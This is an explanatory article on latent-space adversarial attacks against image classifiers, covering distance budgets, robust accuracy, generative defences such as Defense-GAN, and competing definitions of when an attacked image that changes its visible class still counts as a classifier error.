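# Measuring latent-space attacks on image classifiers when the attack changes what people see

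## Classifiers, generative models and attacks in latent space

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or ten kinds of object. To learn how far they can trust a classifier, researchers attack it by altering a correctly labelled picture until the label goes wrong. A latent-space attack searches over short vectors of numbers that a second network, called a generator, turns into pictures. It can therefore change the shape of a digit or a face, whereas older attacks mostly spread faint noise over the pixels. Such an attack is hard to score because it can also change what people see. If it turns a 4 into something that people read as a 9, and the classifier answers 9, the usual procedure still counts this as a classifier error. Readers need to know how often this happens, and how anyone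 could check, to interpret the accuracy figures that researchers publish for defences.

### Adversarial examples and distance budgets

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, which give 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. The network f computes a score for each class from these numbers and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network to keep a loss L(f(x), y) low, where x is the picture and y is its correct label. The loss rises as the network's confidence in y falls.

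An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method. Compute, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then move every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

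x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

This changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the well-known example, in which the network calls a panda a gibbon after a change that no person would notice. In a simpler case from the same 2014 work, a small model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after an attack with ε = 0.25, yet the pattern that the attack added bore no visible relation to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

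An attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture, so researchers set a distance budget, the largest distance they allow between the original and the attacked image. The two most common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST lets an attacker flip two pixels completely from black to white, or make a much fainter change across the whole image.

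### Computing robust accuracy

The standard test of a defence attacks each image in a labelled set within the budget, keeps the old label, and reports robust accuracy, the share of images to which the classifier still gives that label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard with fixed budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard shown in the paper, the top network scored 92.23% on clean images and 66.56% on attacked ones. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which equals one minus the robust accuracy if the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes.

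In principle, robust accuracy is the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Nobody can search that whole region, so the measured figure is an upper bound, and a better attack might break images that survived. Most of the field's concern about evaluation is about this error, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. A perturbation that changed the class people see would have the opposite effect and lower the measured figure, and the procedure has no step to detect this.

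Pixel-space evaluation makes no allowance for changes in the true label because it assumes that none occur. Croce and colleagues include this assumption in their definition, where researchers choose the set of allowed perturbations so that every image in it keeps y as its true label. *RobustBlack* repeats this almost word for word four years later. Goodfellow and colleagues originally argued that a classifier should not react to a change of size ε if a camera or file format would discard it. That argument covers their panda example but not ε = 0.25 on MNIST. For MNIST, they argued that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. So even in pixel space, the justification for larger perturbation budgets depends on someone having looked at the altered images.

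In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) tested their defence on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Its accuracy fell from 88% at ε = 0.1 to 51% at ε = 0.3. They say the pictures at ε = 0.3 are difficult to classify "even by a human". Some of the drop may therefore be due to the pictures rather than the defence, but accuracy doesn't measure the two separately.

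Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, makes the same assumption. Each step attacks the training images and then adjusts the network to give the attacked images their old labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as choosing the network weights θ that minimise the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum runs over all allowed perturbations δ. They approximated the maximum by projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient-sign steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each. Their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as replacing a human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving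 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge neural networks nowhere near as robust as human vision.

### GANs and VAEs

A generator is a network G that turns a vector z of k numbers, called the latent code, into an image G(z) of n numbers, where k is much smaller than n. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. The attacks and defences below use two kinds of generator.

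In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. During training, the generator receives random codes, usually drawn from a normal distribution. After training, it can turn almost any code from that distribution into something like a training image. A GAN has no built-in way to map an image back to its code, so finding the code for a given image requires a search.

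A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that maps an image to a distribution over codes and a decoder that maps a code drawn from that distribution back to an image. One term of the training loss penalises the difference between the decoded image and the original. The other keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution, which prevents the codes from scattering. The decoder can then be used as a generator, like a GAN's.

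### Two attacks side by side

An attacker with a generator can restate the original attack problem in terms of latent codes instead of pixels. In the table, x is the original image, y is its label, and z₀ is the code whose decoded image is closest to x.

| | Pixel-space attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker varies | δ, one number for each pixel | z, a code of k numbers |
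| What the classifier receives | x + δ | G(z) |
| Goal | maximise L(f(x + δ), y) | maximise L(f(G(z)), y) |
| Limit | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with pixel values kept in [0, 1] | ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ ε, or a limit on ‖z − z₀‖ |
| Usual start | x, or a random point near it | z₀ |

The label y is the same in both columns. A latent-space attack also counts as a success when the classifier stops giving the original label, regardless of what G(z) now looks like.

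A small step in z can alter a shape because it changes many pixels together. Near a given code the generator is roughly linear, G(z + η) ≈ G(z) + Jη, where J is the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. Each column of J is a pattern the size of the whole image, and changing one entry of the code adds some of that pattern. Because the generator has learned to reproduce the training images, its patterns tend to follow the ways in which those images differ, such as the slant of a digit, the thickness of a stroke, or whether a loop is open or closed. In a generator of faces, a small step may change the jaw or the hair. A pixel-space attack can in principle add any pattern, and following the gradient usually produces one with little recognizable shape, as with the 3s and 7s.

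All the classes also share one latent space. The generator is continuous, so a path from the code of a 4 to the code of a 9 decodes to a series of pictures that change gradually, and somewhere along it the picture stops being a 4. This path may be short for some pairs of classes. *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020) plots the MNIST test images with similar ones close together, and most digits form separate clusters, but the 4s and 9s overlap.

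A pixel budget on G(z) restricts these changes only if it is tight. A limit on the code alone, the second option in the table, does not set the pixel distance, which also depends on the generator and the direction of the step.

### Generative defences, and the turn to latent space

Researchers in this field first used generators mostly for defence. The idea is that a well-trained generator can produce digits but not digits overlaid with adversarial noise, so replacing the incoming picture with the closest one the generator can make should remove the noise. Defense-GAN does this in three steps.

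1. Find the nearest code. Starting from a random z, the defence reduces ‖G(z) − x‖² by gradient descent, typically for 200 steps. It repeats this from ten random starting points, because a single search often ends in a poor match, and keeps the best code z*.
2. Decode it to get the clean substitute G(z*).
3. Classify G(z*) in place of the picture that came in.

In experiments by Samangouei and colleagues, a strong pixel-space attack reduced the accuracy of four MNIST classifiers to between 3% and 14%. With Defense-GAN, the same classifiers kept between 92% and 99% accuracy. If the search is too short, the substitute resembles the input poorly. Accuracy under attack declines again when the search runs too long, because the generator begins to reproduce some of the noise.

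*Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) replaces Defense-GAN's search with a single pass through an encoder. An ordinary VAE would learn to copy the adversarial noise along with the picture, so Li and Ji trained theirs to reconstruct the clean original from an attacked image. They made twelve attacked versions of every training image, using three attacks at four settings each. Defense-VAE runs about fifty times faster than Defense-GAN, but its basic version was less accurate on MNIST, averaging 94.9% over three attacks and four classifiers against Defense-GAN's 97.4%. It drew level (97.6%) only after they fine-tuned the VAE and the classifier together.

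Defense-GAN's strength came partly from removing noise and partly from making the attacker's gradient hard to compute. A pixel-space attacker who knows the defence needs the gradient of the final answer with respect to the input, and that gradient has to pass back through all 200 steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues counted this as an advantage, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took it as a warning sign. The earlier attack through the unrolled search had no limit on distance from the original image, yet it fooled even the weakest classifier on at most 30% of images. An attack with no distance limit ought to succeed every time, so the low success rate showed that the attack had got stuck and was little evidence about the strength of the defence.

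Their way round it was to stop searching over pixels. Whatever picture comes in, the classifier behind the defence only ever receives some G(z). An attacker can therefore look for a bad z directly, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier errs and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient now passes through the generator once, and the search loop has disappeared from the problem. An ideal version of step 1 would leave such an image untouched, because the generator can already produce it exactly. *Generative Models for Security*, a survey from 2021, *Generative Models for Security* (2021), makes the general point that images from a generative model carry no explicit perturbation for the defence to remove.

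Against an idealised Defense-GAN with a perfect search, the attack by Athalye and colleagues succeeded on every image. It needed an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. The real defence was harder to attack because its imperfect search moved the attacked images away from where the attacker had put them. A second attack, which approximated the gradient of the search, reduced accuracy to 55%. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, then reduced it to 3% with a variant of their Overpowered Attack, which in its full form searches over pairs of codes. They give another reason for working in latent space, which is that searching over k numbers is easier than searching over n.

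In these last two results, the budget was a distance of about 0.005 per pixel, which comes to an ℓ2 distance of about 4 over 784 pixels. That is enough to turn sixteen pixels from black to white, and sixteen well-placed pixels can close much of the top of a 4.

### Latent diffusion models

Recent attacks use much larger generators. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion removes noise from a code step by step, then decodes it with a VAE. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the VAE. It encodes a photograph, adjusts the code for 150 steps to raise the loss of a classifier the attacker has access to, and tries the decoded picture on other classifiers. When that classifier was one common network, the attack succeeded on average 89.9% of the time across nine networks, including the one it was built on, against 83.4% for the best earlier method. Its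 changes are smooth and spread over whole regions of the picture, unlike the fine-grained noise of pixel-space attacks.

Shaar and colleagues set a pixel budget of 16/255 in ℓ∞, four times what RobustBench allows for photographs of this kind. The budget is soft, meaning that the attack can exceed it but is penalized for doing so. They explain that a hard limit would not fit the method, because clipping the decoded picture and encoding it again would spoil the structure of the code, and a limit on the code does not correspond to any particular limit on the pixels.

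## What makes an adversarial example valid

A pixel budget, soft or hard, does not settle what an attacked picture shows. The classifier has made a mistake only if it is wrong about that picture, so a definition of success has to mention the picture's class as well as its distance from the original. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer, o(x) the class that people see in the image x, and x′ the attacked version of an image with label y. Then x′ is a valid adversarial example if

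o(x′) = y and f(x′) ≠ y.

In words, people still see the original class, but the classifier gives another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call o a labelling oracle and let it answer ⊥ for images that show none of the task's classes. They also remark that definitions which rely on an oracle have proved hard to work with. An attacker can run f on a computer as often as they like, but evaluating o takes a person, so researchers have tended to check an easier condition instead.

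### Recognisable, realistic, imperceptible, close

Software engineers who test classifiers often use "valid" for a weaker property. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". This definition is useful because a square-root function can reject a negative number, but an image classifier accepts any array of the right size. A classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car, which the definition excludes. However, the definition doesn't depend on the label the image had before the attack, so a house number 5 that becomes a clear 1 still counts as valid. "Recognisable" is a better word for this property. For one latent-space generator of house numbers, Riccio and Tonella's raters found 90%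 of the images recognisable, but only 9% of those had kept their class.

Other testers use "valid" more strictly. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, had reviewers confirm that each image was a plausible example of its source class, and then counted a fault whenever the classifier gave a different class. An image that passes both checks is a valid adversarial example in the sense above. Because usage varies, a reader who sees "valid" in a results table has to check which question the raters answered.

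An image's realism is separate from whether it still shows the original class. Riccio and Tonella point out in a footnote that a digitally altered dog can remain recognisable as an animal and look extremely unrealistic. The reverse case matters more for latent-space attacks, since a good generator can turn a cat into a realistic dog. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) ask raters how realistic an image looks and, separately, whether it shows an instance of the original class. Their own generator kept the class in 79% of cases and scored 0.75 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rival generators kept it in 46% and 29% of cases and scored 0.44 and 0.39. The order is the same on both measures, but three generators are weak evidence that realism ratings alone would be enough. The house numbers are evidence against it, because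 Riccio and Tonella describe them as looking like real house numbers. Weissl and colleagues also suggest that a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test input even if people can identify the object. That is sensible for testing a system that will only ever receive camera images, but a classifier that mislabels a cartoon pizza is still wrong, because the image still shows a pizza.

Some studies report realism but measure similarity to the original image. In *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), participants ranked seven altered versions of an image by similarity to the original, and the study took a high rank as a sign of realism. A 4 whose top has just closed could rank high because it closely resembles the original, even if people now read it as a 9.

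Another test is whether people notice the change at all. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each looked at 50 pictures of birds and judged whether someone had perturbed them, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. If nobody can tell the attacked image from a clear original, the class has survived, but many visible changes preserve the class too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues deliberately chose changes of 32 brightness steps, which viewers could notice on the screen, and judged that a person with unlimited time would still see the original class.

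A distance budget is the easiest of these checks to run, but it can accept an image whose subject has changed and reject one whose subject hasn't. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size left the goldfinch plainly visible. They also turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image lies closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one for digits could classify any image perfectly by picking the nearest of ten labelled examples, one for each digit. Without one, a very small budget still keeps the class unchanged, but it also leaves out many harmless changes that a classifier should withstand,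 such as moving the digit a few pixels to the left.

### Whose label counts

Under the definition, the true class is what people see in the image. Two other standards are in use, and the most common by far is the label of the starting image. Elsayed and colleagues count an adversarial image as misclassified if the classifier's answer differs from the label people gave the clean image it came from. They state that they assume their small perturbations cannot change the true class, and Croce and colleagues make the same assumption for RobustBench.

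They also argued against defining adversarial examples by human judgement. They wanted to make adversarial examples for people, which would be impossible if an adversarial example were by definition an image that a machine classifies differently from people. Some tasks also have a correct answer regardless of what anyone thinks, and their example is whether a number is prime. They also found it philosophically difficult to say what the real class would be for an image that is no longer a photograph of any real object.

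The example of the primes has little bearing on a generated digit, which is a 9 only because people read it as one. No writer meant it to be something else, whereas people can be wrong about a photograph of a dog because it shows a real dog. The last point, about images of no real object, is a problem for every standard, including the starting label. The starting label is usable because the change is assumed to be small, and a latent-space attack drops that assumption.

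Some generators take the desired class as a second input, which allows a similar standard in which the true class is the one the attacker requested. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, built attacks this way, without a starting photograph, and had people label the resulting images. In the attacks on one MNIST classifier, raters read only 48.3% of the requested 1s as 1s.

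The data distribution offers a standard that involves neither raters nor starting images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, count x′ as an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other class y′.

Here p(y | x′) is the probability, under the true process that generates images and labels, that an image looking exactly like x′ has label y. The condition requires that the classifier err while the original label remains the most probable one. They introduced it for latent-space attacks because, they say, latent space has no notion of perceptual similarity to guarantee that the label stays the same. Their example is a handwritten 5 that an attack changes so much that it is more likely to be a 6, so classifying it as a 6 is not an error.

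This is the clearest of the three standards in theory, and one can compute it on an artificial dataset. Nobody knows p for real handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues replace it with a separate generator for each class, assuming that a generator trained only on 5s will produce only 5s. In practice, this makes the requested class the standard again. The definition also doesn't cover images that the process never produces, because p(y | x′) equals p(x′, y) divided by p(x′), which is zero for those images. Stutz and colleagues argue that ordinary pixel-space attacks create such images, for instance by altering background pixels that are constant in all the real data. By this standard, an image of a panda with adversarial noise may have no most probable class, although everybody who looks at it sees a panda. Tramèr and colleagues accordingly treat the images that people can label as a larger set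 than the images that the data can contain.

Human judgement works for both kinds of attack, but it costs money, raters disagree, and their answers depend on how they view the images. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 70 milliseconds each, and perturbations swayed their answers, though a viewer with more time would have discounted them. Untrained raters also cannot judge every class. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and Elsayed and colleagues merged such classes into six familiar ones, including dog, cat and snake. Riccio and Tonella's full definition refers to human domain experts, presumably for the same reason. Human judgement is the right standard for digits, clothes or common animals when raters have enough time to look.

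### Three notions of adversarial risk

The choice of standard reappears in the mathematics of robustness. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what each compares with the classifier's answer on the attacked image. In every case the adversarial risk at budget r is the probability that a randomly drawn image x has, within distance r, some x′ that counts as a success for the attacker:

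Risk_r = Pr over x [ there is an x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r that meets the success condition ].

Only the success condition varies. The example here is a picture of a 4 that the classifier labels correctly, and an attacked version that everybody reads as a 9. The table shows whether the attack counts as a success for two possible classifier answers to the attacked version.

| Notion of risk | Success condition | Classifier answers 9 | Classifier answers 4 |
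|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | attack succeeds | attack fails |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ o(x) | attack succeeds | attack fails |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ o(x′) | attack fails | attack succeeds |

Prediction change and corrupted instance agree here because the classifier was right about the original. They can differ when it was wrong. If it called the original 4 a 9 and still does after a harmless change, the attack is not a prediction-change success because the prediction is the same. It still counts as a corrupted-instance error because the prediction differs from the original's true label.

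Under the "corrupted instance" notion, x′ is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier is expected to recover what x was. This is reasonable for a smudged digit, but if the smudge has produced a perfect 9, neither a classifier nor a person could tell what the original digit was. Reported robust accuracy still follows this notion because it keeps the original label.

All three notions coincide if the classifier is right on every original image and no x′ within the budget has a different true class from x. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. Without it, a perfect classifier, one with f(x) = o(x) for every image, still has zero error-region risk at any budget, as it should. But its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks may be large, because it correctly changes its answer whenever the true class changes.

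Keeping the old label can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, because failing to respond to a real change is scored as robustness. Diochnos and colleagues showed this for random strings of bits, where the true rule and the classifier's learned rule both have the form "yes if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100. In a random string, about 50 of the 100 bits are 0, so the classifier outputs no, and an attacker must flip all of those zeros to change its output. Their formula gives a prediction-change robustness, the average number of flips required, of 50. But flipping the two or three zeros among the 5 bits that matter makes the true answer yes while the classifier still outputs no. By their bound, error-region robustness, the average number of flips needed to make the classifier wrong, is at most 6.

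Diochnos and colleagues mention a stricter option, which requires the classifier's answer to differ from both the image's old class and its new one. An example can pass this test and still be invalid. If the attack turns a 4 into a 9 and the classifier answers 7, the example passes even though the image has lost its original class. They use the error-region notion by default, which is the right choice for deciding whether the classifier was wrong. Validity also requires that the image kept its original class, which someone needs to know before blaming the error on a harmless change.

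### Hard cases

Consider a digit exactly halfway between a 4 and a 9, so that p(4 | x′) = p(9 | x′). Stutz and colleagues' definition uses a strict inequality, so this image is not an adversarial example whatever the classifier answers. If the starting label decides the correct answer instead, answering 9 is an error when the attack started from a 4 but correct when another attack reached the same image from a 9. Raters will hesitate over such an image, and Weissl and colleagues let them answer "Unsure" and report the share of these answers as an ambiguity score. But if the image moves slightly towards the 4, to 51% against 49%, the strict inequality holds. A classifier that answers 9 then counts as wrong, even though a careful person might well have given the same answer. For errors to be meaningful, the definition should require a margin between the two probabilities.

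An image blurred until it shows no digit is an easier case. The definition at the start of this section excludes it, because o(x′) is ⊥, not y. If the image instead keeps its starting label of 4, any other answer counts as an error. The bare error-region condition counts every answer as an error, because the classifier must choose one of ten digits and cannot answer ⊥. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring the classifier to agree with the oracle only where the oracle assigns a class, and Song and colleagues define their oracle only on images that look legitimate to people.

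If an attack on a 4 produces an image that three raters call a 4 and two call a 9, the verdict depends on the study's rule. Song and colleagues showed each image to five people and took the majority label, which makes this one a 4. Tramèr and colleagues, who were looking for changes of class, accepted a new label only if more than 70% of raters agreed on it, so even a 3–2 vote for the 9 (60%) would not have counted as a change. Riccio and Tonella used two raters per image and discarded images on which they disagreed. Of the ten possible pairs among these five raters, six would disagree, three would agree on 4 and one would agree on 9, so the image could be recorded as kept or changed, or be discarded, depending on which two raters saw it. It is sounder to require clear agreement for either verdict and report the rest as undecided, because a rule that requires strong agreement only for a change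 counts every doubtful image as kept.

If the attack turns a 4 into a clear 9 and the classifier answers 9, the answer is correct according to raters, the data distribution and the error-region definition. It is a mistake only when judged against the starting label. An attacker who turns the 4 on a cheque into a 9 does real harm, but he would do the same harm if a human clerk read the cheque, so the forgery is not evidence of a weakness in the classifier. Song and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the threat as inputs that fool the classifier without confusing people.

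### When the classifier misses a real change

The opposite failure occurs when the attack turns the 4 into a 9 and the classifier still labels it 4. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named this an invariance-based adversarial example, in which o(x′) ≠ o(x) while f(x′) = f(x). The classifier is not sensitive enough to a change that matters, whereas an ordinary adversarial example exploits too much sensitivity to changes that do not. The standard procedure records this failure as a success for the defence.

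A classifier can keep the same prediction under every attack and still be wrong, because it should change its prediction when the attack changes the image's true class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input.

Whether an image is an invariance-based adversarial example depends on which image the attacker started from. Suppose people read an image as a 9 and the classifier calls it a 4. If the attacker started from a 4, the image is an invariance-based adversarial example. If the attacker started from another 9, which the classifier got right, the same image is a valid adversarial example. The 2018 paper shows this algebraically. The classifier is wrong about the image in both cases, and only the description of the error changes.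 For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues insist on a distance budget for invariance-based examples. Without one, an attacker could take any 9 that the classifier calls a 4 and present it as an altered version of every 4 in the dataset.

A classifier can also predict neither the original class nor the new one, such as 7 when the attack has turned a 4 into a 9. The 2018 definition of a perturbation-based adversarial example covered this case, since it required only that the prediction had changed and was wrong for the new image. The 2019 definition excludes it by also requiring that the true class stay the same. Weissl and colleagues state both versions, asking in their text for test images that keep the original label but requiring in their formula only that the oracle and the classifier disagree. Predicting 7 is an error, but the image is not a valid adversarial example because its true class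 has changed.

The table below lists the possible outcomes when an attack moves an image of a 4 towards a 9 and the result is recognisable.

| | Classifier answers 4 (old class) | Classifier answers 9 (new class) | Classifier answers 7 (third class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class kept: people still see a 4** | Correct answer, scored as correct | Valid adversarial example, scored as an error | Valid adversarial example, scored as an error |
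| **Class changed: people now see a 9** | Invariance-based adversarial example, scored as correct | Correct answer, scored as an error | Wrong answer on an image that lost its class, scored as an error |

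## How a latent-space attack turns one class into another

Attacks on latent codes can easily change the class of an image, and a classifier that correctly identifies the new class is then scored as wrong. The class can change easily because of what the attacks maximise, how the latent space connects the classes, and how large a change researchers allow. The dispute began with the Overpowered Attack, which Jalal and colleagues used to reduce the accuracy of Defense-GAN to 3%.

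### A search over pairs of codes

Jalal and colleagues started from a generative defence that they call invert-and-classify. It works like Defense-GAN, but rejects an input that is η or more from the closest image its search finds. To break it, an attacker needs a real image x and an altered image x′ within ε of it, both within η of something the generator can produce. The classifier must also give different answers to the generated substitutes, G(z) and G(z′). The distance from G(z) to x is at most η, from x to x′ at most ε, and from x′ to G(z′) at most η, so the substitutes are at most 2η + ε apart. The attack leaves out x and x′ and searches for the substitutes directly:

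maximise L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε.

Here L compares the classifier's class scores for the two images and is large when the scores favour different classes. To enforce the limit, the search subtracts a penalty for excess distance and increases its weight while the images are too far apart.

The attacker is "overpowered" because the formula also lets it choose the outcome of the defence's search. The maximum is therefore a worst case. If it is small, no change of size ε to a real image can do much harm, even when the defence's search returns a poor match.

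The formula has no label y. Jalal and colleagues stress that neither G(z) nor G(z′) need be a real image or close to one, so neither has a class label from a dataset. The attack succeeds when the classifier assigns different classes to two nearby images, and both classes may be correct. The allowed distance between the images also grows as the generator gets worse. If ε is 1.5 and the generator reproduces real digits with an error of up to 1, the two images may be up to 3.5 apart.

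Even a perfect classifier would fail this test. Along a path from a code whose image it labels a 4 to one whose image it labels a 9, the label must change somewhere. Because the generator is continuous, the images just before and after the change can be arbitrarily close together. The classifier can keep L small only if its confidence drops near the change, so that the two images get nearly the same scores even though their top classes differ.

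The experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, fits this account. Jalal and colleagues attacked a network that sorts faces by gender. They aimed for an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value between the two images in a pair, and called a pair "valid" if its mean distance was below 0.0005, whatever class the images showed. In the first attack, 93% of the pairs were valid, and the classifier gave different answers to the two faces in 57% of those. The faces tended to show features of both classes, and the two faces in a pair often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes. Jalal and colleagues describe such images as borderline, so a classifier that gives different answers to the two faces has not clearly made a mistake about either.

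After Jalal and colleagues trained the classifier on such pairs, it still assigned the two images to different classes in 22% of them. But the average divergence between the class probabilities for the two images fell from 2.47 to 0.08, which they interpreted as a softened decision boundary. None of the original pairs changed the complete defence's classification, because its search did not find the exact images the attack had chosen.

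### The version used against Defense-GAN

An attack on Defense-GAN has to start from a given test digit x with label y, so Jalal and colleagues fixed one side of the pair. They also had to allow for the defence's imperfect search, so they added random noise of length σ to the decoded image and demanded that the classifier err on average over the noise:

maximise the average of M(G(z) + noise) over z, subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051.

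M is the highest score among the nine other digits minus the score for y, so M is positive when the classifier gives the wrong label.

1. Find the code whose image is closest to x, and start there.
2. Decode the current code, make 100 noisy copies of the image, and add up M over them.
3. Move the code in the direction that raises this total, less a penalty for exceeding the distance limit.
4. Repeat the whole search several times and keep the best result.

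The two accuracy figures reported for Defense-GAN, 3% and 5%, come from different settings of its search. With the 20,000 steps and 20 starting points that Athalye and colleagues had used, and σ = 0.5, the new attack fooled the defence on 97% of the 10,000 test digits. With the 200 steps and ten starting points that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended, the defence's output varied more from run to run. Jalal and colleagues then tried six noise lengths between 1 and 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

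### Why the search crosses the true boundary

A hypothetical path through the latent space turns a 4 into a 9, with positions running from 0 to 1. People start seeing a 9 at 0.50, but the classifier switches to 9 at 0.48, so the only valid adversarial examples on this path are between 0.48 and 0.50. The first attack by Athalye and colleagues trades distance against error, so it would tend to stop just after 0.48 and find one of them. In the attack by Jalal and colleagues, M keeps rising as the picture becomes a clearer 9, so the search continues until it has used up the budget. If that happens at 0.70, the picture is a 9 and the classifier labels it correctly.

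If the classifier switches at 0.52, the path no longer contains any valid adversarial example. Both attacks still count as successes on it, because at 0.53 neither the classifier nor people give the image its starting label.

The noise term has the same effect. It favours images that the classifier still assigns to another class after a disturbance, and these tend to lie well past the switching point.

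How often this happens depends on the gap between the classifier's boundary and people's. The classifier that Athalye and colleagues trained reached 99.3% accuracy on ordinary digits, so the two boundaries are probably close over most of the pictures a generator is likely to produce. But accuracy on ordinary digits is weaker evidence about unusual ones. A latent space has many directions, and the attack searches for one in which the classifier changes its label before people would. Moving in such a direction produces a valid adversarial example, and latent-space attacks surely find some of these.

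*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) isolates the classifier's role in whether an attack changes what people see. In one experiment, the attack targeted a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a digit by looking up the most similar stored examples. It changed the image's pixels to move it away from stored digits of its own class and towards those of other classes. The attacked images began to look like digits of the target class, whereas images made to fool a robustly trained network did not. The paper concludes that the nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary between digits was closer to the human one. The visual comparison covers only four digits, but it supports the idea that if a classifier mislabels few images close to the original, an attack has to change the digit to succeed. A generator has a similar effect because it makes the attacker change strokes instead of adding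 faint noise.

### Images between the classes

The path from 4 to 9 exists because a generator's latent space has no gaps. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) turned this observation into a theorem in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. They assume that the real images of each class form a separate region, with sufficiently wide gaps between regions. They then consider the set of all images whose probability density is at least some threshold λ. For real data, with a suitable λ and mild assumptions about noise, this set consists of separate pieces, each containing at most one class.

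Suppose a generator draws its random codes from a mixture of n_Z normal distributions, while the real data has n_X separate regions. If the generator is continuous and n_Z is smaller than n_X, the generated images cannot form as many separate regions as the real ones, because a continuous function cannot split a connected set into separate pieces. The generator is therefore fairly likely to produce some images that the real process would hardly ever produce. An ordinary GAN or VAE draws its codes from a single normal distribution, so n_Z is 1, while MNIST has ten digits.

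Jang and colleagues tested this on artificial two-dimensional data, which can be plotted, with classes shaped as two crescents, three spirals or two circles. Generators with one normal distribution too few produced bridges between the classes. Generators with one distribution per class, each trained on its own class, mostly kept the classes apart. The bridges also harmed invert-and-classify. After points were pushed slightly away from the crescents, invert-and-classify with the ordinary generator returned points that were on average 0.65 from where they had started, compared with 0.15 for the class-aware generator. Some of the points returned with the ordinary generator lay on a bridge, in neither class.

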